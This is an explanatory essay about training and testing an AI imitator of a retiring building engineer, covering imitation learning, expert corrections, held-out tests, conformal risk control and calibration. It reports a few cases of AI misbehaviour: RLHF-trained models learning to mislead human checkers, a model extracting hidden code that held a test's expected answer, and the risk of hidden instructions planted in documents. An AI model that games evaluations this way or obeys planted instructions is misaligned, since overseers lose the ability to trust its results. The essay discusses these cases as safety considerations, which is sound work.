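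In an influential earlier study, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested whether imitation can make up for a weak base model. They fine-tuned small open models on users' conversations with ChatGPT, then asked about 70 crowd workers to compare these models' answers with ChatGPT's in a blind test. The workers rated about 70% of the imitations as equal or better.

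But on standard tests of knowledge, factual recall and programming, the imitations did no better than their base models, and sometimes worse. They had learned ChatGPT's confident, orderly way of answering. When asked to compare two machine-learning methods, one imitation produced an introduction, a list of differences and a summary, just as ChatGPT did, but its account of the differences was completely wrong. The crowd workers either lacked the knowledge to notice such errors or did not take the time to check. A building owner reading an imitator's review would have much the same trouble noticing errors.

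The experiments also showed that starting from a larger base model helped far more than adding imitation data, and that narrow imitation worked much better than broad imitation. After training on about 6,000 ChatGPT answers to one kind of factual question, a model came close to ChatGPT's accuracy on that kind of question. The engineer's firm may therefore do better to train an imitator on report reviews alone than on all of the engineer's work.

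Later work has made the original conclusion look too pessimistic. *The False Promise* tested models of at most 13 billion parameters, which are very weak by current standards, and trained them mainly on finished answers. According to *TraceForge* (2026), DeepSeek has since passed reasoning ability from its R1 model to smaller ones by training them on selected examples of worked reasoning. *TraceForge* also cites evidence that training on reconstructed reasoning can beat training on answers alone. The engineer's record contains few examples of worked reasoning unless the firm gets her to explain her decisions before she leaves.

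Even when a model learns from worked reasoning, it can pick up only the style. *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (2026) reports that models trained on a stronger model's reasoning copied the length of that reasoning without learning when a long argument was needed. They scored .34 on the paper's measure of "cognitive alignment", while their base models scored .53. This measure is different from accuracy, so the trained models may still have solved more problems.

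A student can also pick up a teacher's biases along with its ability. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) found that models trained on a stronger model's reasoning stereotyped people considerably more than the baseline did. They also declined only about 8% of questions about events too recent for them to know about. Removing wrong answers from the training material may not prevent this. *Imprinting* (2026) used only answers that had passed a correctness check, from teachers that weighed safety against practicality differently, and still found that such training can shift a student's behaviour. Likewise, the engineer's firm could delete every report in which she was wrong and still pass on her leaning towards cost or caution.

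To find out how her record affects the quality of the reviews, the firm has to compare hers, the imitator's, and those the base model writes without her record. Suppose independent engineers read 100 of each without knowing who wrote them, and judge that 80 of hers are sound, compared with 84 of the base model's and 87 of the imitator's. The imitator wrote seven more sound reviews than she did, but adding her record accounts for only three of the seven. If the imitator had written 82 sound reviews, it would still be better than she is, but her record would have made the base model worse.

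## What do the expert's corrections add?

The 900 marked-up reports show how the engineer handled drafts by human inspectors, but not how she would handle the imitator's mistakes, some of which no inspector would make. Until she retires, the firm can have her correct the imitator's work. Her corrections can teach the imitator things the reports can't, provided she notices its mistakes.

### Compounding error

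An imitator is more likely to lead itself astray when it follows a building for years, with each step depending on the last, than when it reviews a single draft. Suppose an owner promises to repair a leaking joint, and the imitator wrongly records the repair as finished in the building's file. The next inspector reads the file and doesn't photograph the joint, so the next draft doesn't mention the leak. The engineer always kept such defects open until she had proof of the repair, so her record contains no file with this error. Without an example of how to recover from it, the imitator will probably let the leak pass again.

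This is compounding error: one small mistake leads an imitator into situations its record never covered, where it makes more. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed how quickly the damage can grow. Let T be the number of steps in a job, and let ε be the chance at each step that the imitator departs from what the expert would do, measured in situations the expert got into. If a single step can cost at most 1, then

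imitator's expected cost ≤ expert's expected cost + T²ε

The square arises because the imitator could make its first mistake at any of T steps, and that mistake could spoil up to T steps. With a 1% error rate and 10 steps, the total extra error can be as high as 10² × 0.01 = 1, equivalent to one completely wrong step per job.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a remedy named DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. It works in rounds:

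1. Train an imitator on the expert's record.
2. Let the imitator do the job, and keep every situation it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what she would have done in each of those situations.
4. Add her answers to the record, train again on the whole of it, and repeat.

In early rounds the expert can take some of the steps herself, so that a badly trained imitator doesn't spend its time in situations that a better one will never reach.

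If the imitator's error rate in its *own* situations is ε, the extra cost is at most uTε, where u is the most that one wrong step can add to the total if the expert handles everything afterwards. When mistakes are easy to correct, u is about 1, and the same example gives 1 × 10 × 0.01 = 0.1.

| Steps in the job | Bound for plain imitation (T²ε) | Average number of ruined steps if a mistake ruins its own step and all later ones | Bound with the expert's corrections (uTε, with u = 1) |
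|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | about 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 100 | about 37 | 1 |

The comparison slightly favors DAgger, because the 1% error rate covers different cases in the two bounds. For plain imitation it applies to cases like those in the record, while for DAgger it applies to whatever situations the imitator encounters, and the expert may have to label a great many of these before the rate falls to 1%.

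DAgger's advantage also depends on mistakes being easy to repair. If the imitator forgets to ask for a photograph, the engineer can ask for it later, but if it tells an owner that a dangerous balcony is safe, the engineer may be unable to do anything useful afterward. In the worst case, u is as large as T, and the bound for DAgger is no better than the old one.

### When plain imitation is enough

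The old bound is a worst case, and later work has shown that plain imitation can do better. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analysed training with the logarithmic loss, the one used in the car-park example. They proved that the extra cost need only grow in proportion to the number of steps, with no corrections at all, under three conditions:

- The model is capable of representing the expert exactly.
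- The expert always does the same thing in the same situation.
- The model applies one learned rule at every step, as it does when a single set of weights handles the whole job.

They also proved that, without further assumptions, methods that consult the expert during training can't improve on this in general. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the imitator's shortfall did not grow as the task got longer.

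A language model easily meets the third condition, but the engineer is unlikely to meet the second, because on some drafts she changes her decision one time in ten. Foster and colleagues show that the squared growth can return when the expert is inconsistent.

The first condition is probably harder still. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, studied models that can't fully represent the expert and found that errors again grow with the length of the job. One possible cause they mention is that the expert could observe something the model can't, as with the hollow-sounding concrete. They prove that this growth affects every method that scores a model one step at a time, including methods that learn from corrections. A method that avoids it exists in principle but takes too much computation to be practical.

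Foster and colleagues measure the expert's effort in whole jobs. The case for corrections looks better if the firm counts individual answers instead. *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (2024) counts each situation the expert labels, and proves that corrections can then beat plain imitation if mistakes are easy to recover from. This is closer to the engineer's situation, because she can correct one entry in a building's file without redoing ten years of inspections.

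### Experiments with language models

*Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections* (Lauffer, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea on AI agents that fix software bugs, which can take 80 turns of searching, editing and running tests. A weaker model, the student, starts on a bug. After a random number of turns, up to 30, a stronger model takes over and finishes. In one run, the student failed to find the bug in 29 turns, and the stronger model then found and repaired it. The researchers discarded runs that went in circles or whose final program failed its tests, then trained the student on the stronger model's turns in the remaining runs.

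The "expert" in this study was therefore a model, not a person. The larger student's expert was Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the smaller student's was an open model with 32 billion parameters.

The larger student initially solved 31.2% of the 500 bugs in SWE-bench Verified, a standard test set. Training on 3,000 complete runs by the expert raised this to 36.0%. Training instead on 961 corrected runs and 961 complete ones raised it to 39.0% with fewer examples in total, and increasing the complete runs to 2,000 raised it to 40.0%. In early trials, the mixture also did better than either kind of run alone, so the engineer's firm should train on her corrections together with her old reports, rather than on the corrections alone.

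When the researchers also trained the student on its own turns before the handover, its score dropped to 31.8%, erasing nearly all of the gain. So the firm should include the imitator's mistakes only as context to respond to, and never train it to copy them.

Lauffer and colleagues also found direct evidence of drift. They compared, turn by turn, the working history of students that had already learned from the expert with the expert's own. The gap narrowed until about turn 10, widened sharply until turn 30, and then kept widening.

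Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, stayed closer to the original method. At each turn, they randomly chose whether the student or a stronger model acted, choosing the student more often as training went on. The stronger model gave its own answer at every turn, whichever model acted, and the student trained on these answers.

| Training | Bugs solved, 4-billion-parameter student | Bugs solved, 8-billion-parameter student |
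|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Plain imitation | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| Stronger model takes over once and finishes | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| Student and stronger model alternate at random | 27.3% | 29.8% |

These students are small by current standards, so only the differences between methods matter. Li and colleagues also measured how far the smaller student's choices were from its teacher's in situations the student had reached through its own choices. With plain imitation, the distance fell from about 0.27 to 0.10 and then rose to 0.126 as training continued, while with corrections it stayed near 0.10.

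The engineer can't label thousands of turns overnight, as a model can. If she needed ten minutes to finish each job the imitator had started, 961 jobs would take her 160 hours, or about four working weeks. Labelling every step would take far longer. Lauffer and colleagues suggest that people could supply the corrections but did not try it, so it is unclear how much of the gain would remain with a human expert, who gets tired.

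### Four ways to correct

The engineer can correct the imitator in several ways, and they differ in how much she has to do and how much she reveals.

| Form | What the imitator can learn | What it costs her | How the firm may misread it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement answer | Her decision and her wording, complete | The most time, since she starts from nothing | As a sign that everything in the imitator's version was wrong |
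| Edit | Which passages she wouldn't let stand | Little extra, if she has to fix the review anyway | As approval of everything she left unmarked |
| Choice between two drafts | Which of the two is better overall | One click, but two drafts to read | As approval of the winner, when both may be wrong |
| Comment | The rule or reason behind a change | A sentence or two | As a general rule, when she meant one building |

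Edits require no extra work from the engineer, but they don't include her reasons. Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, had a language model guess users' reasons for their edits. After each edit, the model writes down a preference that would explain it, such as a liking for bullet points. When a new document arrives, the system finds the most similar earlier documents and adds the preferences inferred from them to the model's instructions. The model's weights stay the same, and the user can read and change the recorded preferences.

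Gao and colleagues scored their system by edit distance, the smallest number of pieces of text that must be added, deleted or replaced to turn the draft into the user's version. Across 200 documents in each of two tasks, its drafts needed less total editing than those of the alternatives they tried. But GPT-4 simulated the user, and the simulated user's preferences were all about style.

Edit distance would be a poor measure of how much the engineer's corrections matter. Changing "reinspect in twelve months" to "reinspect in two months" replaces one word and could prevent a collapse, while tidying a clumsy paragraph might replace forty. The hairline-crack drafts show that her reasons would also be harder to guess than a preference for bullet points.

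Replacement answers take longer to write, but the system may not need many. Shaikh, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback*, used fewer than ten examples per person. Their method, DITTO, has the model write many versions of its own. It assumes that the person's version is better than all of them and that the model's later versions are usually better than its earlier ones. These assumptions turn a few examples into many comparisons to train on.

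In a study with 16 people who edited emails drafted by GPT-4, DITTO's win rate was 12 percentage points higher than that of ordinary fine-tuning and 27.9 points higher than that of prompts the people wrote themselves. They apparently showed what they wanted better than they described it. Shaikh and colleagues also found such examples about ten times as efficient as choices between two drafts.

DITTO's assumption is reasonable for emails, where the writer decides what counts as good. It is riskier for a cracked beam. If the engineer replaces a salt test with another inspection, the method will treat the salt test as the worse answer.

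Choices between drafts are also noisy. In *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022), Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI reported that the people they hired to compare answers agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

The best evidence from larger numbers of real users comes from products. *Improving Cursor Tab with Online RL* (2025) describes how the code editor Cursor learns from whether programmers accept the edits it suggests. The new version made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. These are the company's own figures, and they cover its users as a whole. They also show that a system can raise its acceptance rate partly by withholding suggestions when its confidence is low.

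### Correcting a profile file

COLLEAGUE.SKILL, the tool for building profile files, accepts corrections in ordinary language, such as "she would push back here". Zhou and colleagues describe two routes for handling these corrections. If a correction concerns manner, the tool stores a record with three fields: `scene`, `wrong` and `correct`. For the engineer, `scene` might be a draft with a photograph missing, `wrong` might be "It may be helpful to include a further image", and `correct` might be "Where is the photograph of the other face?"

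If the correction concerns the work itself, the tool writes a patch for `work.md`, the file that holds her methods. A patch whose heading matches an existing section replaces that section, and any other patch goes at the end of the file. The tool archives the current version before it applies each patch, then raises the version number and rebuilds the files that the AI agent loads. The user can list the old versions and restore any of them.

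The three-field record would arguably be more useful for decisions than for manner, because it stores the case with the correction. If the engineer overrules the imitator on one salt-damaged car park and the patch replaces the whole section on cracks, an exception for one building could replace a rule that was right for the rest. The firm could guard against this by running the imitator on a few dozen old reports after every patch, and rolling the patch back if decisions that used to be right have changed.

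Zhou and colleagues did not test whether corrections improve a skill, and they list this as an open question. They also warn that corrections can build in the bias of whoever makes them or make a disputed point look settled. This will matter more once the engineer has left, when someone else will be writing corrections such as "she would push back here".

### How corrections go wrong

The engineer can correct only the mistakes she notices. In *What Errors Do Peer Reviewers Detect, and Does Training Improve Their Ability to Detect Them?* (2008), Sara Schroter and colleagues put nine major errors into each medical paper they sent to about 600 reviewers for the *British Medical Journal*. On average, the reviewers reported about three or fewer. If the engineer missed errors at a similar rate and the firm treated unmarked text as approved, most of the imitator's mistakes would go back into training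 as examples of good work.

Tiredness makes this worse. Jeffrey Linder and colleagues, in *Time of Day and the Decision to Prescribe Antibiotics* (2014), found that doctors' odds of prescribing antibiotics for respiratory infections were 26% higher in the fourth hour of a session than in the first. The patients may have differed somewhat from hour to hour, but the doctors were probably also choosing the easier option as they tired. For the engineer, the easier option is to leave a draft uncorrected. She will also contradict herself, and the imitator learns very little from two opposite corrections of the same kind of draft.

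A more worrying problem is that she may approve reviews because they read well. Suppose one review in five contains a wrong decision. She catches 70% of these when the wording is plain, but only 40% when it is confident and polished. She will approve 86% of the plain reviews and 92% of the polished ones. A system trained to win her approval will learn to write polished reviews, even though they are wrong just as often.

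Jiaxin Wen and colleagues observed this effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to produce answers that people prefer. After the training, the models were no better at the tasks, but the rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% on questions about a long text and by 18.3% on programming problems. These people had three to ten minutes to check each answer. The engineer knows her field far better than they knew the texts, but her time would also be limited.

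The firm can check her corrections the way it measures her consistency, by slipping drafts she corrected a month ago back into her work without her marks. If she now decides differently, the firm can ask her which decision she stands by before training on either. This catches lapses but misses any mistake she makes every time, because her two decisions will match.

Outcomes can reveal some of the mistakes she makes every time, but only for cracks that someone has tested. If she struck out the imitator's request for a salt test and a later test finds salt, the firm should train on the result and discard her correction.

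Asking her for a reason whenever she changes a decision also helps. If she points to something in the draft, such as the distance between a crack and a column, the imitator can learn from it. If she mentions something that isn't in the draft, such as the hollow sound, the firm knows that its inspectors need to start recording it. If she can't give a reason, the change may reflect skill she can't put into words, or it may be a lapse, so the firm should show her the draft again later. Her reasons won't always be the true ones, as the shoppers with the identical stockings showed, but the firm can at least check a reason that mentions a fact.

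### What the correction rate measures

A log of corrections can also show whether the imitator is improving. For each review, the firm would record the kind of building, what the imitator recommended, what the engineer changed and why. It should count changed decisions separately from changed wording, so that minor edits aren't mistaken for corrections of dangerous advice.

Suppose the imitator writes 200 reviews a month, and the number of decisions the expert changes falls from 48 in the first month to 24 in the sixth. The imitator may be making half as many mistakes, or the expert may be catching them half as often.

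| | First month | Sixth month, if the imitator improved | Sixth month, if her attention slipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews with a wrong decision | 60 | 30 | 60 |
| Share she catches | 80% | 80% | 40% |
| Decisions she changes | 48 | 24 | 24 |
| Wrong reviews that go out | 12 | 6 | 36 |

The log looks the same in both cases, but six times as many wrong reviews go out in the second. Both things can happen together, because people find errors harder to spot as they become rarer. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers look for a tool in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when one image in a hundred did. An expert who comes to trust the imitator may read even less carefully.

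To tell the two cases apart, the firm has to measure what share of errors she catches. It could add known errors to some of the drafts, with her agreement, and take them out before anything goes to a client. If she finds 16 of 20, she is catching about 80%, so her 24 corrections suggest that about 30 reviews were wrong.

A second reader can provide a similar estimate. Suppose her successor reads the same drafts separately and finds 20 wrong decisions, 16 of which she also found. She has again caught 80% of the errors someone else identified. There are probably more errors than this rate implies, because both readers may miss the same subtle ones.

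The correction rate can also change for reasons unrelated to the imitator or the engineer. It will fall if the month's buildings are simple or if the firm has begun to send the hard cases elsewhere, so the firm should compare rates only across cases of similar difficulty. When the engineer retires and her successor takes over the corrections, the rate may rise suddenly although the imitator hasn't changed. The log will then measure agreement with the successor, and if the firm keeps training on the new corrections, the imitator will gradually learn the successor's judgement instead of the engineer's.

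## How can one test whether its work may go out unchecked?

A low correction rate is no reason to stop reading, because the rate can fall when the reader stops noticing mistakes. The firm needs a test in which it knows how carefully people looked. It can build one from held-out cases, which are old reports it didn't use to build the imitator. The imitator then reviews them as if they had just arrived.

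### A test on the 900 reports

Suppose the firm builds the imitator from the oldest 600 of the 900 marked-up reports and holds back the newest 300. The imitator then reviews the inspectors' original drafts of those 300. The firm types up the engineer's handwritten marks in the same layout as the imitator's reviews, shuffles the two sets together, and sends them to engineers at other firms, who grade each review without knowing whether it came from the engineer or the imitator.

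If the outside engineers mark the expert's reviews as well as the imitator's, they can judge how good the imitator's reviews are separately from how closely they match hers. If the imitator copied one of her mistakes, the engineers would count an error against both.

They should also count serious errors separately from differences of taste. Before anyone starts, the firm has to define a serious error in writing, for instance as advice that leaves people exposed to a danger a competent engineer would have acted on. By that definition, missing the salt test would be a serious error, but asking for the next inspection in ten months instead of twelve would not. If both went into a single score, a few hundred harmless differences could hide a review with a serious error.

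Kassis, whose own tests of judgement were too easy to show anything, recommends holding out later cases for testing when the builders can interview or shadow the expert. He would compare what the expert and the system notice, when each stops looking, and what each decides.

### Why the split should follow time

A random split would make the test easier. The engineer reviewed many buildings more than once, and the 2024 report on a car park may repeat most of the 2021 report. If the 2021 report is in the test and the 2024 report is in the training material, the imitator can score well by copying from the later report. With a split by date, it can draw only on earlier reports and has to handle inspectors and report templates it has not seen before, as it will in real use.

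The date also makes it easier to clean the rest of the record. The engineer may have emailed an inspector about one of the 300 buildings or shown it in a lecture, so the firm should leave out everything she wrote after the 600th report.

After the test, the firm will want to rebuild the imitator from all 900 reports. The new version will probably be better, but the outside engineers won't have marked it. The same is true of a version built on a newer base model.

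The firm has less control over the base model's training data. Public authorities publish some inspection reports, and newspapers cover buildings that fail. If the training data included the outcome of a case, the model's review may be partly recall. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) ran into a related problem in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, when they had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures in geometry. Eight already had solutions, six of them in published work, and the model had wrongly listed five of the eight as open. The best protection is to test on reports newer than the base model's training data that have never been online.

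A system with access to tools may even find the answers during the test. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that GPT-5.6 Sol had extracted hidden source code detailing the expected answer to one of its tasks. The firm should keep the engineer's marks on a computer the imitator can't reach.

### What a clean result proves

Suppose the outside engineers find no serious error in the imitator's 300 reviews. If its true error rate is *p* and its errors are independent, the chance of such a clean result is

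(1 − p)³⁰⁰

An imitator that makes a serious error in about one report in a hundred (*p* ≈ 1%) would still pass the test 5% of the time, so the firm can rule out only error rates above 1% with 95% confidence. For *n* clean cases, that limit is about 3/*n*.

| Cases with no serious error | Highest error rate still possible at 95% confidence | Serious errors a year at that rate, with 50 reports a week |
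|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1.0% | 26 |
| 900 | 0.33% | about 9 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | about 3 |

These are upper limits, and the true number may be zero. But showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases without an error, and the engineer leaves only 900 reports. Testing on all 900 would leave the firm none to build from. Collecting 3,000 new ones would take 60 weeks, during which people would still have to check every report.

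Finding one error among the 300 raises the limit from 1.0% to 1.6%, and finding two raises it to 2.1%. The limit also depends on what share of serious errors the outside engineers would notice. If they would notice only 80%, the limit when they find none is about 1.2%.

One expert's record is therefore rarely enough to prove that an imitator is safe against rare errors, but it is much better for detecting a bad imitator. An imitator that makes serious errors in 5% of reports would make about 15 in 300 reports, and its chance of making none is about one in five million.

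The firm can learn more from the test by choosing harder cases. Suppose only 30 of the 300 drafts contain a dangerous defect. A clean result on those 30 would limit the imitator's misses only to 9.5% of such drafts. If the firm could assemble 300 drafts that all contain a dangerous defect, a clean result would limit the misses to 1%. Since such drafts make up a tenth of the firm's work, that is 0.1% of all reports, the same limit that a clean result on 3,000 ordinary cases would give. But at that rate the engineer's 900 reports contain only 90 such drafts, so the other 210 would have to come from other firms.

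### Letting only some reports through

An imitator that isn't reliable enough for every report may be reliable enough for some. The firm can delegate selectively by having the imitator give each review a confidence score and releasing only those above a threshold. To choose the threshold, the firm ranks the 300 test reports by score and calculates the error rate that each possible threshold would have produced. A graph of that rate against the share of reports released shows how errors trade off against hours of reading saved.

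Here is an invented example in which the imitator made six serious errors.

| Share passed | Reports passed | Serious errors among them | Error rate | Highest rate still possible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 300 | 6 | 2.0% | 3.9% |
| 80% | 240 | 2 | 0.8% | 2.6% |
| 60% | 180 | 0 | 0% | 1.7% |
| 40% | 120 | 0 | 0% | 2.5% |

Passing 180 of the 300 reports looks like the best choice, though even with no errors among them, the error rate could still be about 1.7%. Over a year, 60% of the firm's reports comes to 1,560, of which about 26 could be wrong. An imitator that reviewed all 300 without an error would have the same upper limit of about 26 a year. Selective delegation has turned an imitator that would have failed the test into a system that might pass it.

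The limits in the table also assume that the firm fixed the threshold before it saw the results. If it instead chose the lowest threshold with no errors above it, the absence of errors is partly luck. Even a score that ranked the reports at random would, on average, put about 42 of them ahead of the first of six errors. The firm should therefore confirm the threshold on new cases. At 50 reports a week, about 30 would score above the threshold, so it would take six weeks to collect another 180, while a person still read every report.

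### Conformal risk control

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, give a rule for setting such a threshold that comes with a guarantee. The firm first chooses α, the average loss it is willing to accept. Here the loss for a report is 1 if it would go out unread with a serious error, and 0 otherwise. The firm then picks the most permissive threshold at which

(serious errors passed + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

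where *n* is the number of test reports. With 300 reports and α = 1%, the threshold may let through two errors, since 3/301 is just under 1%. In the example, the firm could pass 80% of its reports.

If α is 0.1%, even a threshold with no errors gives 1/301, or 0.33%, so the firm cannot pass any reports unchecked. It would need at least 999 test reports before the rule could allow any through. This is fewer than 3,000 because the rule gives a weaker guarantee. It limits the expected loss, which the textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains is an average over both the test sample and the new case. If many firms followed the rule, each with its own sample, their average error rate would be within the limit, but a firm with a lucky sample could be well above it.

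The 1% is also a share of all the reports that arrive, not of those the firm releases. If 80% go out unread, up to 1.25% of them could contain serious errors. The rule requires a loss that never rises as the firm becomes more cautious, but the error rate among released reports can rise, since a stricter threshold may hold back 80 good reports and still release the same two bad ones. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends the method to such cases, including selective image classification, but the guarantee is looser if small changes in the data would move the threshold a lot.

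The method also assumes that the test reports and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that the new report could just as well have been one of the 300. The method assumes nothing about how the imitator works, so people can use it on a system they can't inspect. *CARE* (2026), for example, applies it to invented statements in AI-written medical summaries.

But the firm's reports will stop being exchangeable when its clients or inspectors change. If the firm knows how the mix has shifted, for example that car parks are now twice as common, it can give the old car-park cases more weight. For changes it can't describe, Angelopoulos and colleagues prove a bound that adds up the differences in distribution between the new case and each test case. With 300 test cases, an average difference of a third of a per cent adds up to 1, which makes the bound too loose to guarantee anything.

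### How well models know when they are wrong

Neither the threshold nor the guarantee will save the firm much reading if the imitator is as confident when it is wrong as when it is right. A system is well calibrated if, for example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) compares the confidence and accuracy of 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six kinds of question. On average, their confidence was 88% and their accuracy was 79%. They were underconfident on easy questions and overconfident on hard ones, which is a problem for the firm because it wants to hold back the hard cases. On the hardest questions about how long a person would live, their confidence that an answer was close enough was 34.2%, but the true chance was 9.6%.

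More recent models still have this problem. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) audited models from six companies and found that 120 of 167 wrong answers came with a stated confidence of about 80 or more out of 100. GPT-5.6 Sol gave almost all its answers a score between 90 and 100, so a confidence threshold would have done little to separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

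Models also differ a great deal. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 four-choice questions, written by hand and kept private so that no model could have trained on them. Each model's score was the average squared gap between its stated probability and the result, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better, and guessing at random while always stating 25% would score 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, but five models scored worse than 0.1875. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, was among the newest, so the firm can't assume that a new base model will be better calibrated than the old one.

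AI agents that carry out whole tasks can be even less accurate in estimating their own success. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, found that some agents that succeeded 22% of the time predicted a 77% success rate. The estimates were best calibrated when the researchers told the agents to look for bugs. The firm could likewise have the imitator argue against its own review before it gives a score.

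A threshold can still work without accurate probabilities, as long as wrong reviews tend to get lower scores than right ones. Khaitan and colleagues found that a model's scores can rank cases usefully even when they are far off as probabilities. After removing conjectures that were already solved or badly stated, they had 87 left. GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra gave itself an average chance of 61.7% on these and solved nine, or 10.3%. But in a random pair of one solved and one unsolved conjecture, the solved one had the higher score about 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The model solved 4 of the 17 conjectures it rated at 75% or more, and 5 of the other 70.

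That ranking helps a mathematician decide what to try first. It would help the firm much less, because an error would outrank a sound review in more than a quarter of such pairs. The 71% is also a rough figure, because it is based on only nine successes.

No score can reflect information that isn't in the draft. The 40 hairline-crack drafts read alike, so a well-calibrated imitator would be about 75% sure that each should stand. The firm would then send all 40 to a person, who would still need to know to tap the concrete. An overconfident imitator would pass all 40, including the ten that needed urgent tests.

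### Imitators that ask

The firm could compare several theories about how the engineer decides and consult her when their predictions differ, rather than rely on the imitator's own confidence estimate. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, developed a version of this idea for jobs that never restart, such as following one building for decades.

Their imitator begins with a list of candidate models of the expert. Each candidate gives a probability for everything she might do in any situation, and each has a weight. Whenever she makes a decision, the candidates that gave it a high probability gain weight. At each step, the imitator then does three things:

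1. It selects the leading candidates. A candidate qualifies if its weight is at least a set fraction, α, of the total weight of itself and all the candidates ranked above it. (This α has nothing to do with the one in conformal risk control.)
2. For each possible action, it finds the lowest probability that any leading candidate gives.
3. It takes each action with that lowest probability, and asks the expert with whatever probability is left over.

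Suppose there are three leading candidates for how the engineer would treat the stained crack in the car park.

| | Let it stand | Reinspect in twelve months | Test for salt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate A | 10% | 70% | 20% |
| Candidate B | 10% | 60% | 30% |
| Candidate C | 10% | 20% | 70% |
| Lowest | 10% | 20% | 20% |

The lowest probabilities add up to 50%, so the imitator asks her the other half of the time. If her answers rule out candidate C, the lowest probabilities become 10%, 60% and 20%, which add up to 90%, and it asks only 10% of the time. The imitator asks because it is uncertain what she would do. Once all the candidates give the same one-in-ten chance that she lets such a crack stand, the imitator will also let one in ten stand, without checking whether she is right.

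Cohen and colleagues prove that the probability of asking shrinks towards zero over time, although the imitator may never stop asking. With high probability, its behaviour also becomes the same as the expert's. If an event, such as a disaster, would have been extremely unlikely with the expert in charge, they can limit its probability with the imitator in charge, from the first step. The rarer the event would be under the expert, the lower the limit, though the limit falls slowly.

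The method was tried on a simulated travel agent who chooses restaurants for three fussy clients, with about half a million candidate models. Over 32,768 steps, the imitator asked for help about 487 times on average, and no client left in any of 20 runs. Clients wanted a recommendation at about three steps in eight, so the imitator asked for help with about 4% of these decisions.

The proofs assume that one of the candidates is exactly right about the expert. Cohen and colleagues accept that this is often unrealistic, since any computer model of a person will be somewhat wrong. Someone also has to set α well below the correct candidate's starting weight, which nobody knows. The guaranteed limits are also enormous. The theorem about asking caps the sum, over all steps, of the cube of the probability of asking, rather than the number of questions. With three possible actions, a starting weight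 of 1% for the correct candidate and an α of 0.01%, that cap is about seven quadrillion, so the imitator could ask at every one of its first seven quadrillion steps without exceeding it. The travel-agent trial, which was a simulation, suggests but doesn't guarantee that the imitator would ask far less in practice.

The method has two further problems in the engineer's office. The theory applies only if the imitator sees everything that influences her, so it doesn't cover the hollow-sounding concrete. She also has to be available to answer the imitator, and she is about to retire.

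A firm could borrow the idea by fine-tuning five copies of the base model on different parts of the record and sending any report on which the copies disagree to a person. Cohen and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which imitators became more robust when they deferred to the expert in such cases. However, none of the theorems covers this shortcut, and five copies of one base model may all make the same mistake.

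### What a passed test doesn't cover

The 300 test reports are a sample of the firm's past work, so the limits calculated from them apply only to work of the same kind. Suppose the firm starts inspecting timber buildings, which the engineer never reviewed. If these make up 2% of next year's reports and the imitator gets one in five seriously wrong, the firm will send out about ten dangerous reports that the test could not have predicted. The firm should send reports on any new kind of building to a person, however confident the imitator is, until it has tested the imitator on that kind.

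Changed rules are harder to spot because the reports look the same as before. If a new building code halves the maximum width of crack that owners may leave unrepaired, an imitator that learned the old limit from 600 reports may keep applying it with full confidence. The test answers will also be out of date, so rerunning the test would count the mistake as correct.

The test is also valid only if nobody is trying to get a bad report through. An owner who wants to avoid a repair might photograph only the sound face of a beam. An inspector who has noticed that "hairline cracking, no displacement" always passes may start writing it about wider cracks. Someone could hide instructions to the AI model in the text of a document. A 1% average error rate offers little protection against this, because a person who finds one input that the imitator wrongly passes can use it repeatedly. The firm would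 have to pay someone to look for such inputs before release.

### Long tasks

An imitator that follows a building for years stays responsible for it between inspections. Xu and colleagues treat this continuing responsibility as a separate dimension of delegated work, because the system has to carry information across waiting periods and work out what is still unresolved. Even if one error doesn't make later ones more likely, an imitator that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete 100 steps without an error only about 37% of the time.

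METR's measurements show how much the length of a task matters. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon, which measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete, where length is the time a human expert takes. METR's tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, gives the task lengths at which METR predicts a model will succeed 50% and 80% of the time.

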